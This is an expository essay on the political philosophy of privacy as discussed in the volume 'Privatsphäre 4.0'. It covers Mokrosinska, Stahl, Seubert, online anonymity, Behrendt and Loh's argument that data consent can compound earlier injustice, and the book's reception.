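If courts and parliaments have to protect privacy, they also have to weigh it against other goods, and the usual justification for privacy puts it at a disadvantage. Dorota Mokrosinska, a philosopher in Leiden, draws on Kirsty Hughes's work on the case law of the European Court of Human Rights. The court treats public security and free speech as essential interests of a democratic society, but it treats privacy, understood as a protection of autonomy, as a personal interest. Weighing one person's wish to be left alone against everyone's safety already favors safety.

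Mokrosinska blames the view that people need detachment from social and political life to be autonomous, and that privacy provides it. She thinks autonomy is politically embedded, so people who claim privacy are often protecting a form of political engagement. To show this, she turns to political liberalism, John Rawls's theory for societies whose members will never agree about religion or the good life. Such people can still govern themselves together if they justify laws with reasons they can all accept. Rawls allows religious arguments in politics if citizens eventually back them up with public reasons of this kind. According to Behrendt and colleagues, Mokrosinska argues that this kind of politics requires a bounded private realm.

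Suppose a devout Catholic and an atheist sit on a town council that must decide whether to fund a hospital. They can discuss waiting times and costs as long as neither has to defend their beliefs about God. If someone publishes what each has told friends about the other's beliefs, the two may find it hard to keep judging each other's figures on their merits.

The example also shows a gap in the argument. Political liberalism requires speakers to hold back certain reasons, and they can do this even if no right to privacy stops other people from finding things out. Everyone in town may know that the councillor goes to Mass, and she can still argue about waiting times. Mokrosinska therefore also needs to claim that exposure makes this restraint harder, by tempting listeners to look for the "real" motive behind every public reason. That is plausible, but it depends on how much the listeners already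 distrust the councillor.

Titus Stahl, a philosopher in Groningen, also rejects the picture of privacy as a retreat, but he focuses on people who are already speaking in public. He starts from Jürgen Habermas, who died in March 2026 and whom *Habermas's Case for Democracy* describes as above all a theorist of the public sphere. Habermas held that private and public autonomy are "co-original". Citizens can deliberate freely only if they have private liberties, and they can work out what those liberties should be only by deliberating. On this view, privacy is a part of self-government as well as a useful tool for it. Stahl's chapter examines several arguments for this internal connection. One is that privacy rights protect political debate from an inequality of knowledge, in which some participants know far more about the others than the others know about them.

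Stahl develops a related argument at length in an English article, *Privacy in Public*. He observes that traditional arguments suggest people who intentionally make something public, such as a political speech, do not deserve privacy protection for it. He replies with Habermas's distinction between communicating, where people try to convince one another with reasons, and acting strategically, where they try to produce an effect. Someone who monitors a debate in order to steer it takes part in the conversation without the others realising it. For example, a woman at a rally argues that rents are too high, and an analyst records her remark as a sign that people like her respond to messages about housing. A campaign then uses the remark to influence her neighbours, whom she had meant to persuade with reasons. Stahl draws here on feminist philosophy of language, which studies how listeners can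 keep a speaker from doing what she means to do with her words.

Stahl also goes beyond Nissenbaum here. He accepts her idea that the norms of a context should govern information, but the obvious norm of a political rally is that anyone may listen. If that is the norm, the analyst breaks no rule. Critics of surveillance therefore need to know what good the public sphere provides. Stahl draws on Habermas to answer that it provides democratic legitimacy. The editors also say that his chapter shows the limits of Nissenbaum's approach.

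The argument leaves it unclear when listening becomes strategic. Politicians have always adjusted their speeches to applause, and democracy would be worse if they didn't. Secret profiles of individuals are probably unacceptable and published opinion polls acceptable, but much modern campaigning falls between the two.

Anonymous comments on news sites are a good test for both authors, since commenters hide something about themselves while taking part in public debate. Eva Weber-Guskar's chapter is about these comments and the ambivalence of anonymity. The editors write that she wants to strengthen anonymity "über eine pseudonyme Erkennbarkeit hinaus" (beyond pseudonymous recognisability). Read literally, this means that readers should not be able to recognise a commenter even by a lasting pseudonym. It could also mean that lasting pseudonyms are the special kind of anonymity that online debates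 need. The two readings differ considerably if anonymity comes in degrees, as it does in Kümpel's research survey lecture *Auswirkungen von Anonymität und Pseudonymität auf die öffentliche Kommunikation* (2024).

A common worry about anonymity is that people behave badly when they cannot be held to account. *Deliberation and Identity Rules* (2019) quotes the philosopher Martha Nussbaum on a forum whose anonymous users humiliated women and bore no responsibility for it in the real world. The study covers 45 million comments on the *Huffington Post* website. Their language became more complex when the site made users authenticate their accounts but let them keep pseudonyms, and less complex when it moved the comments to Facebook, where users went by their real names. This result favours lasting pseudonyms, though complex language can still be insulting. In *Beyond Anonymity*, Lecheler, Jaidka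 and colleagues studied incivility directly. They built a social media platform, had people discuss gun rights on it and found no support for the hypothesis that personal anonymity makes discussions less civil.

For Mokrosinska, a nurse who criticises her hospital under a false name is a clear case of privacy that serves political engagement. On Stahl's argument, it also matters who can find out her real name. In 2022 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that some long-standing Facebook users could use pseudonyms towards others, but that Facebook could still require their real names when they registered. Cornils (2024) notes that the ruling still concerned the old European data protection directive and drew on the Union's fundamental rights. Eichenhofer distinguishes horizontal from vertical privacy, and in these terms the nurse has privacy towards other users but none towards the company,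 so the inequality of knowledge that worries Stahl remains.

A lasting pseudonym has another weakness now that language models can match texts to their authors, because every comment adds to the text that can identify the nurse. This supports the literal reading of Weber-Guskar's thesis. But if nobody can recognise anybody, a lobbyist can post under twenty names and pass for a crowd, which is the kind of strategic action that Stahl wants to keep out. A newspaper could check that each account belongs to one person and give that person a new name in every discussion. This would stop the lobbyist from posing as a crowd, although the nurse would have to trust the newspaper.

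Mokrosinska's and Stahl's arguments are compatible. She explains why politics needs some things to stay outside it, and he explains what people need protection from when they take part in it. But neither argument gives the supermarket customer much reason to complain about her diabetes score, since she was buying groceries rather than taking part in politics. For her case, the older justification from individual autonomy is still better.

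### Does privacy protect people from domination or hide it?

Sandra Seubert, a political theorist in Frankfurt, coordinated the research project in which Eichenhofer wrote his book and Mokrosinska collaborated. But she writes from the tradition of critical theory, which never considered the private sphere innocent. According to Behrendt and colleagues, she wants to make domination "in and through the private" visible and open to criticism, and so reassure readers about what privacy is worth. Domination in the private refers to power within the home, a familiar feminist subject. Domination through the private is less obvious because it works through things people do freely in their own time.

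Seubert (2018), in *Das Private ist politisch!*, an article for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1968 protests, takes this second idea from Max Horkheimer and Theodor W. Adorno. In 1944 they argued that the entertainment industry, through radio and film, creates needs and satisfies them in standardised ways, until leisure resembles work and people can hardly imagine living differently. Seubert concedes that their account leaves no room for an audience that watches ironically or critically. But she keeps their claim that the market has entered private life, and finds better evidence for it now than they had. Users of social networks supply the data themselves while they chat with friends. Dagi Bee's beauty videos had 3.7 million subscribers on YouTube. Such creators often film in their own rooms, and their apparent authenticity helps sell products from attached online shops.

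She also discusses the theorist Michael Betancourt, who describes everyday communication as unpaid labour. Companies rearrange people's messages with algorithms and treat the result as their own product, although the writers created the value. His description helps to show who profits, but paying people for their messages would be an odd remedy. A person who earned money from every chat would have even more reason to treat her friends as an audience, and she would face the same difficulties as with data ownership.

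Seubert's theory centres on the paradox that seemingly voluntary choices can restrict freedom. For example, the parents of a school class might organise everything in one messaging app. Each of them joined because the others were there, and each new member made it harder to stay away. Nobody forced them to join, but a father who dislikes the company's terms can now leave only if he is willing to miss the news about his child's class trip. No single parent is to blame, so Seubert criticises the shared way of life, which she calls a form of life, rather than the individuals.

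She adds that a critical theory need not accept what people first say about their choices. Like Loh's test for defective practices, this invites the objection that the theorist claims to know better than the people concerned. The objection matters in practice when the state acts on the theorist's diagnosis, and Eichenhofer devotes a section of *e-Privacy* to whether "data paternalism" is a proper response to people who endanger themselves. In the case of the messaging app, a milder solution would overrule no one's choice. A law could require messaging services to exchange messages with one another, so that the father could leave the app without leaving the group.

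Seubert and Hagendorff contradict each other. Hagendorff counts people's everyday conduct as evidence against the demand for privacy, while Seubert counts it as a possible effect of power. To decide between them, one would have to see what people do when refusing is easy. In April 2021, Apple began to require iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. By most counts, the majority of those asked refused. Many of them had let such tracking happen for years, so their earlier conduct was poor evidence of what they wanted. On this point Seubert has the better argument. *Offenbarung und Kontrolle* nevertheless finds one merit in the post-privacy position, its reminder that the private has always had repressive sides.

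Seubert's position conflicts with Mokrosinska's less than it seems to. Mokrosinska defends a private realm so that citizens can leave their deepest disagreements out of politics, while Seubert wants to bring private conduct into politics. But a liberal can ask who does the housework without asking what the couple believes, and Rawls himself did not exempt the family from principles of justice. The two positions do conflict when a couple gives its faith as the reason the wife has no money of her own. Mokrosinska's argument protects the couple's faith, but Seubert would ask whether the wife could have refused the arrangement.

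## Behrendt's later work on data and consent, and the book's reception

Whether a person could have refused is also a central question in Behrendt's later work with Loh on data. In *Informed consent and algorithmic discrimination*, Behrendt and Loh (2022) connect the seemingly voluntary sharing or selling of data with how automated decisions later affect the people who shared it. The article appeared in a special issue of the *Review of Social Economy* on apps and devices that collect data about people's bodies to change their behaviour. The issue grew out of a workshop in Munich in July 2019. In *Introduction to the special issue ‘digital behavioral technologies, vulnerability, and justice’*, its editors, Herzog, Kellmeyer and Wild (2022), complain that bioethics has mostly looked at single patients and their ability to consent. They want to know how such technology affects groups that are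 already worse off.

### From consent to discrimination

Behrendt and Loh start from the claim that members of vulnerable groups are often more likely than others to give away their data. According to Herzog and colleagues, they mention three possible reasons: some people lack digital literacy, some need the money, and some suffer from "cognitive scarcity", in which worrying about money leaves less attention for other decisions. These factors can lead people to hand over data even if they would rather protect their privacy, so Behrendt and Loh doubt that such consent can justify what is then done with the data.

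The three reasons are not equally strong. Attempts to replicate research on cognitive scarcity have had mixed results. Lack of digital literacy is a better reason, but the remedy it suggests, better education, would not help someone who fully understands the terms and needs the money. Financial need is the most persuasive of the three, but it is not enough on its own. Most people take a job because they need the money, and few would call their employment contracts invalid for that reason. Selling data differs from taking a job because sellers can hardly know what they are giving up.

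An example from the same special issue supports this. Tereza Hendl and Bianca Jansky studied how the makers of 14 period and fertility apps advertised them between 2017 and 2020. The advertisements promised women a better understanding of their bodies, control over them and ownership of their reproductive health. After the Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade* in June 2022, American users had to worry that prosecutors might ask for the record of a missed period. A woman using such an app in 2019 could not have known that she was agreeing to this, however digitally literate she was.

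A discount on car insurance shows how the steps of the argument connect. Suppose 1,000 drivers each pay an insurer 800 euros a year. Half cost the insurer an average of 600 euros each and the other half 1,000, but it cannot tell which half a driver belongs to. It offers 80 euros off to anyone who installs an app that records speed, braking and the time of day. A cleaner who takes home 1,500 euros a month accepts, since the discount is more than 5 percent of her monthly pay. A lawyer who takes home 6,000 euros declines, because the discount is little more than 1 percent of his and he dislikes being tracked by a company.

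The insurer learns from the recordings that people who drive at night cause higher costs. The next year, it drops the discount and charges tracked drivers either 600 or 1,000 euros, depending on how they drive. The cleaner now pays 1,000 because she drives to work at four in the morning to finish before the office staff arrive. The lawyer can see from the new prices that his daytime commute would qualify for the lower one, and install the app after all. But the cleaner cannot get her old price back by deleting the app. Once all the drivers who are cheaper to insure have joined, only the expensive ones remain untracked, so the insurer has to charge them 1,000 euros too.

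A night porter who never installed the app therefore also pays 200 euros more than before. Like the supermarket customer with the diabetes score, he is worse off because of what strangers agreed to, and their consent may have been entirely voluntary. So Behrendt and Loh cannot rely on doubts about consent alone, and need an independent reason why the higher price is wrong.

### Compounding an earlier injustice

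They find that reason in the work of the American legal philosopher Deborah Hellman, who argues in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2018) that people have a general duty not to make an earlier injustice worse, even if somebody else committed it. She uses this duty to explain why a rule that applies equally to everyone can still wrong some of them.

Hellman takes the idea from a 1969 American court case about a paper mill. The mill had long kept black workers out of its better-paid jobs. When it opened these jobs to everyone, it still promoted people according to how long they had worked in them or in the jobs leading up to them. Black workers therefore came last, however many years they had spent at the mill. The court prohibited this seniority system, which did not mention race but excluded black workers again because they had been excluded before.

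The insurer may be doing something similar. Suppose the cleaner trained as a bookkeeper, but employers kept rejecting her because of her foreign surname, so she cleans offices before dawn. The insurer had no part in that, but it charges her for driving at night, which is a consequence of the employers' injustice. Behrendt and Loh call compounding an injustice in this way a form of morally wrong discrimination. They add that the people affected are then even more exposed to further discrimination based on the additional data. Herzog and colleagues mention looking for a job or a flat as examples.

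The insurer could reply that the price is accurate. Night drivers cost more to insure, and if the cleaner pays less, someone else has to pay more. On Hellman's account, accuracy is not enough to justify the price, because the mill's records of who had worked where were presumably accurate too. Accuracy is not always a defence in European law either. In 2011 the European Court of Justice ruled that insurers could no longer charge men and women different premiums, even though young men have more car accidents than young women.

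The insurer also cannot tell whom it is wronging, which is a harder problem. A baker who chose his trade because he likes the early hours also drives at four in the morning, but not because of any injustice. To treat him and the cleaner differently, the insurer would have to investigate why she works at night, and would learn far more about her than the app records. A duty to avoid compounding injustice could therefore become a reason for more surveillance. The better solution is to leave the time of day out of the calculation for everybody. The baker would then get a benefit he has no special claim to, but that seems a minor drawback compared with questioning the cleaner about her life.

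Behrendt and Loh also sort cases of discrimination by whether anyone intends to affect a "socially salient" group and whether the decision relies on a proxy, a variable that stands in for membership of the group. A group is socially salient, roughly, if belonging to it matters in many areas of life, as with women or an ethnic minority. An insurer that dislikes immigrants and openly charges them more is an easy case. If it charges by postcode to target the same people, it uses a proxy but still has the intention. The cleaner's insurer has no such intention, and night driving is at most a rough proxy for belonging to a group that employers have treated badly.

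Herzog and colleagues report that Behrendt and Loh think Hellman's idea covers these unintentional cases too, because such practices violate people's legitimate expectations about just social structures. This shifts attention from the insurer's motives to what people may demand of institutions, but makes it less clear who has to act. The cleaner may be entitled to a society that does not make her pay more because of past injustice, but that does not mean her insurer must bear the cost alone, and a competitor without such scruples could undercut it. A law that binds all insurers would address both problems.

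Behrendt and Loh classify the wrong of compounding injustice as discrimination, while Hellman treats that classification as a separate question. The cleaner has the same moral complaint under either name, but the classification affects which cases the argument covers. People who buy the same combination of groceries are not a socially salient group, and a rich customer with a high diabetes score may have suffered no earlier injustice for the supermarket to compound.

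### Is it paternalistic to doubt someone's consent?

The cleaner might resent Behrendt and Loh's doubts about her consent, because she wanted the 80 euros. If the state declares her agreement invalid because she is poor, it takes away an option that richer people keep and treats her as less capable of deciding than the lawyer. This objection is serious because Behrendt and Loh are concerned with people whom others have often refused to take seriously.

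*»Ich habe nichts zu verbergen«*, an article on data protection from Goethe University Frankfurt, gives a general reply to the charge of paternalism. It argues that data protection law protects a person's self-determination rather than replacing her judgement of what is good for her with the legislator's. This is convincing for rules that require a company to explain itself or to accept a refusal, but less so for a ban on the discount, which would overrule the cleaner whatever the ban's purpose.

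Still, one can accept Behrendt and Loh's argument without banning anything she does. If the wrong lies in compounding injustice, the law can let her install the app and forbid the insurer to raise her price for driving at night. Such a rule protects her by restricting the company rather than her. She may still lose something, because an insurer that can do less with her data will probably offer her less for it. People usually accept this kind of loss in tenancy law, which also limits what landlords can get tenants to agree to.

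Herzog and colleagues make broadly similar proposals for digital behavioural technologies in general. They want potential users to take part in design, and they call for laws to prevent harm and reforms to address the underlying disadvantages. Such reforms would help the cleaner most, because she would be driving to work at eight if employers had judged her applications fairly.

Behrendt and Loh returned to the subject in a German post on the philosophy blog *praefaktisch* on 29 November 2022. Universität Stuttgart lists the post under a title that includes *Vulnerabilität* (vulnerability) as well as consent and discrimination.

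### Behrendt against alarmism

Three years before the article, Behrendt had sounded more optimistic. The communication scholar Fred Turner had argued in the monthly *Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik* that the vision of digital liberation had turned into authoritarian oppression. In his reply, *Wider den Alarmismus* (Against Alarmism), Behrendt (2019) called this verdict as one-sided as the early enthusiasm for the internet.

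He concedes much to Turner. Governments and corporations, he writes, have taken over the internet against the public interest and hollowed out privacy, and the self-determination of citizens is under radical threat. But the essay opposes alarmism, and he disagrees with Turner about the cause. He blames human greed, lust for power and convenience, and argues that smartphones do not sell anyone's data. Since people brought this situation about, he argues, they can also change it, and he thinks that talk of inevitable doom discourages them from trying.

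Behrendt also sees benefits that Turner overlooks. People can get information from many free sources and depend less on the mass media to be heard. He concludes that digital media reduce inequalities of knowledge. *Privatsphäre 4.0*, which he co-edited in the same year, starts from the suspicion that companies and state agencies know far more about citizens than citizens know about them. Both claims can be true because they concern different kinds of knowledge. For example, a pensioner can now read a court judgment that only lawyers used to see, but the company whose search engine she uses to find it learns what she is worried about.

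Behrendt's main example of an opportunity is work. He cites studies from Stuttgart in which people with severe intellectual disabilities benefited considerably from a system that helps them assemble products. In 2015 a United Nations committee found that Germany was far from providing an inclusive labour market, and Behrendt hopes such systems can help people who would otherwise have no work to find it.

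This example raises the problem that he and Loh later wrote about. Behrendt co-wrote a 2018 chapter on assistance systems for manual production, whose title, as listed by Universität Stuttgart, mentions projection, depth sensing and greater efficiency. Such a system has to track what a worker's hands are doing to show her the next step at the right moment. Her employer could use the same data to see how slowly she works. If the system is her only way into a job, she can hardly refuse to let it observe her, and an employer who used the recordings to select staff would make the system a new obstacle to getting work.

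The essay and the article nevertheless fit together fairly well, because both are about participation. In the essay, Behrendt writes that people will find it increasingly hard to take part in politics, society and the economy without taking part digitally. He uses this to argue for digital skills, but it is also a reason to doubt that people freely accept a platform's terms, since those who refuse are excluded.

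The essay's explanation of what goes wrong is harder to reconcile with Behrendt's later work. Greed and lust for power explain why a company deceives its customers, but they do not explain the insurer's behavior very well, since it may have wanted only accurate prices. "Convenience" is also a poor explanation for the cleaner, who took the discount because she needed it. By 2022 Behrendt had a better account of such cases, in which ordinary decisions add to old disadvantages without anyone intending it. This makes the problem harder to solve than the essay suggests, because better intentions would not be enough.

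He had already given concerns more prominence in September 2019, at least in the title of another post for *praefaktisch*, "Bedenken first!" (Concerns first!). The title reverses the Free Democrats' 2017 election slogan, "Digital first. Bedenken second." In 2023, he and Tobias Störzinger had an introduction to the ethics of digitalization under contract for publication in 2025.

### The reception of *Privatsphäre 4.0*

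No published review of *Privatsphäre 4.0* has turned up, so nobody seems to have assessed in print whether the editors' case for rethinking privacy succeeds. The lack of reviews is a poor measure of the book's quality, since journals review only some edited academic collections.

The book's clearest traces are in the later work of its own contributors. Ochs, Loh and Eichenhofer each returned to the subject of their chapter in publications between 2020 and 2022. The chapters were thus part of lasting research projects, but the later publications are weak evidence of the book's influence, because the three would probably have continued their projects anyway.

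It is much harder to show that outsiders used the book. Berger and colleagues' explanation of the privacy paradox resembles Ochs's table, but the contrast between equal and unequal relations is common in research on privacy, so the resemblance does not prove that they took the contrast from him.

The book may have reached fewer readers because most of its chapters are in German. English-speaking philosophers who discuss Loh's account of privacy will presumably cite his 2018 article in English.

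Behrendt and Loh's 2022 article is in English, but it also has few recorded citations. EconPapers, an index of economics research, listed only one as of 20 March 2025. It probably misses much of what philosophers and lawyers write, so the true number may be higher.
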